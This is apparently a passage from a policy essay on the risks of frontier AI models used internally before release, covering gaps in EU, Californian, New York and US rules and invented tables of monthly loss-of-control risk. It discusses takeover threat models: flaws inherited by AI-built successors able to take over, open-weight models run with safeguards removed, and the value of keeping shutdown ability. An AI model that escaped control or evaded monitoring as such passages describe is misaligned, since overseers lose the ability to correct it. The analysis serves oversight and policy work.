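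On 7 April, Anthropic made a separate decision to restrict the release of Mythos Preview, though its safety policy didn't require this. The company chose partners that maintain important software and let them use the model only for cybersecurity. By November, it was offering Fable to everyone and Mythos only to organisations that applied (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Restricting release makes misuse by outsiders harder and limits how many copies run, but it doesn't address any risk from the six weeks in which the company's own staff had already been using the model.

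### What the law covers before release

Kwon and Casper compared four sets of rules as they stood in January 2026:

| Rules | Use inside the company | What could slip through |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Probably covered once a company puts a system into service for its own use | Systems solely for scientific research; changes the company considers too small to reassess |
| California's SB 53 | Covered | Use that falls short of "extensive", which the law doesn't define |
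| New York's RAISE Act | Covered, within New York | The same undefined term |
| US federal bill on AI risk evaluation | No enforcement until a company releases the system | Any system the company keeps to itself |

Even where the rules apply, they fit finished products better than systems that change every week. California and New York require quarterly summaries of internal use, so a model could enter internal use just after one summary and reach the public before the next. Neither state has an independent way to check what companies report. By comparison, the US nuclear regulator has on-site inspectors with access to live monitoring data.

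Regulators may have more power than they use. *AI Behind Closed Doors* examined more than 20 legal texts and found that, in most, "deploy" could cover more than public or commercial release. But a regulator can't apply the law to a system it doesn't know exists. In September, Chan and colleagues concluded that mandatory reporting either covered internal AI research inadequately or didn't specify what companies should measure.

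Outsiders therefore depend on what companies choose to disclose. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* praises Anthropic for voluntarily revealing a lot in August, some of it alarming, but a company with worse news could have kept quiet.

### Why the danger could come later

A company can switch off a new model in its first weeks and only delay some projects. If people gradually hand over more decisions to AI, switching off the model two years later might stop payments and deliveries and cut off access to hospital records.

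Successors built by AI could also inherit flaws that few people had looked for. Kwon and Casper quote Amodei as saying that Claude plays a "very active role in designing the next Claude". A flaw might first appear in a model too weak to take over and be passed down to a later model that could.

Other developers will also build dangerous systems after the first one does. Yudkowsky expects five others to be able to destroy the world two years after the leader can. In April 2026, the gap between companies in hacking capability was much shorter. Two days after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, Axios' *OpenAI plans new product for cybersecurity use* (2026) reported that OpenAI was finalising a similar product for a small group of partners.

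If each of six developers independently has a 95% chance of getting through its own first period safely, the chance that all six do is about 74%. Later developers could do better by learning from the leader, or worse if they are less careful.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, add another period of danger. They have generally trailed the best closed models by some months. When one reaches the level of the first capable system, nobody can recall it, and some users will remove its safeguards or run it without monitoring. Defenders will have had those months to prepare. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to its partners partly so that they could fix flaws in important software before other people had a model that could find them.

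Yudkowsky thinks that preparation of this kind wouldn't be enough, and that the leader would have to use its aligned system for some drastic act that stopped anyone else from building a misaligned one. His example is destroying all the world's graphics chips, though he doesn't advocate it. If he is right, the first developer must build a system that is both safe and extremely powerful, which makes the first period harder. If stronger defences or an international agreement could contain later systems, the first period would be easier, but people would have to keep up those protections for years. On either view, getting through the first period safely is necessary but doesn't end the danger.

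### Three invented patterns of risk

The best time for precautions depends on how the risk changes from month to month. In the following invented examples, the monthly risk is the chance of permanently losing control in a given month, if it hasn't already been lost. At a constant 1%, the chance of getting through 24 months is 0.99<sup>24</sup>, or about 79%, so the total risk is about 21%.

| Monthly risk | Total over two years | First three months |
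|---|---|---|
| 1% throughout | 21% | 3% |
| 10% at first, halving every month | 19% | 17% |
| 0.1% at first, growing by 15% every month | 17% | 0.3% |

The totals are similar, but the risk comes at very different times. In the growing pattern, it rises to about 2.5% by the last month. The halving pattern fits a world in which a dangerous system would act quickly, so getting through its first weeks without incident is good evidence that it is safe. The growing pattern is a better fit if reliance on AI, AI-built successors and the spread of capable models matter more.

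Suppose a company can afford precautions that halve the risk, but only for three months:

| Monthly risk | Two-year total with precautions in months 1 to 3 | Two-year total with precautions in months 22 to 24 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% throughout | 20% | 20% |
| 10% at first, halving every month | 11% | 19% |
| 0.1% at first, growing by 15% every month | 17% | 14% |

If the risk halves every month, early precautions prevent nearly half of it and late ones almost none, so a brief pause before internal use suits this case. If the risk grows, early precautions hardly help, and protections need to last. Examples include keeping people trained to work without AI and preserving the ability to shut systems down.

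The halving pattern assumes that only one dangerous system arrives. If a much stronger model restarted the pattern every three months, the two-year total would be about 77%. Companies would then need to repeat their strictest precautions for every such model, including those that looked like routine upgrades.

Three months without a disaster would be weak evidence about which pattern applied. Someone who initially thought all three equally likely would still give the halving pattern a 30% chance. Averaged across the patterns, the risk over the remaining 21 months would be about 13%, compared with 19% at the start, so people who relaxed at that point would still face most of the original risk.
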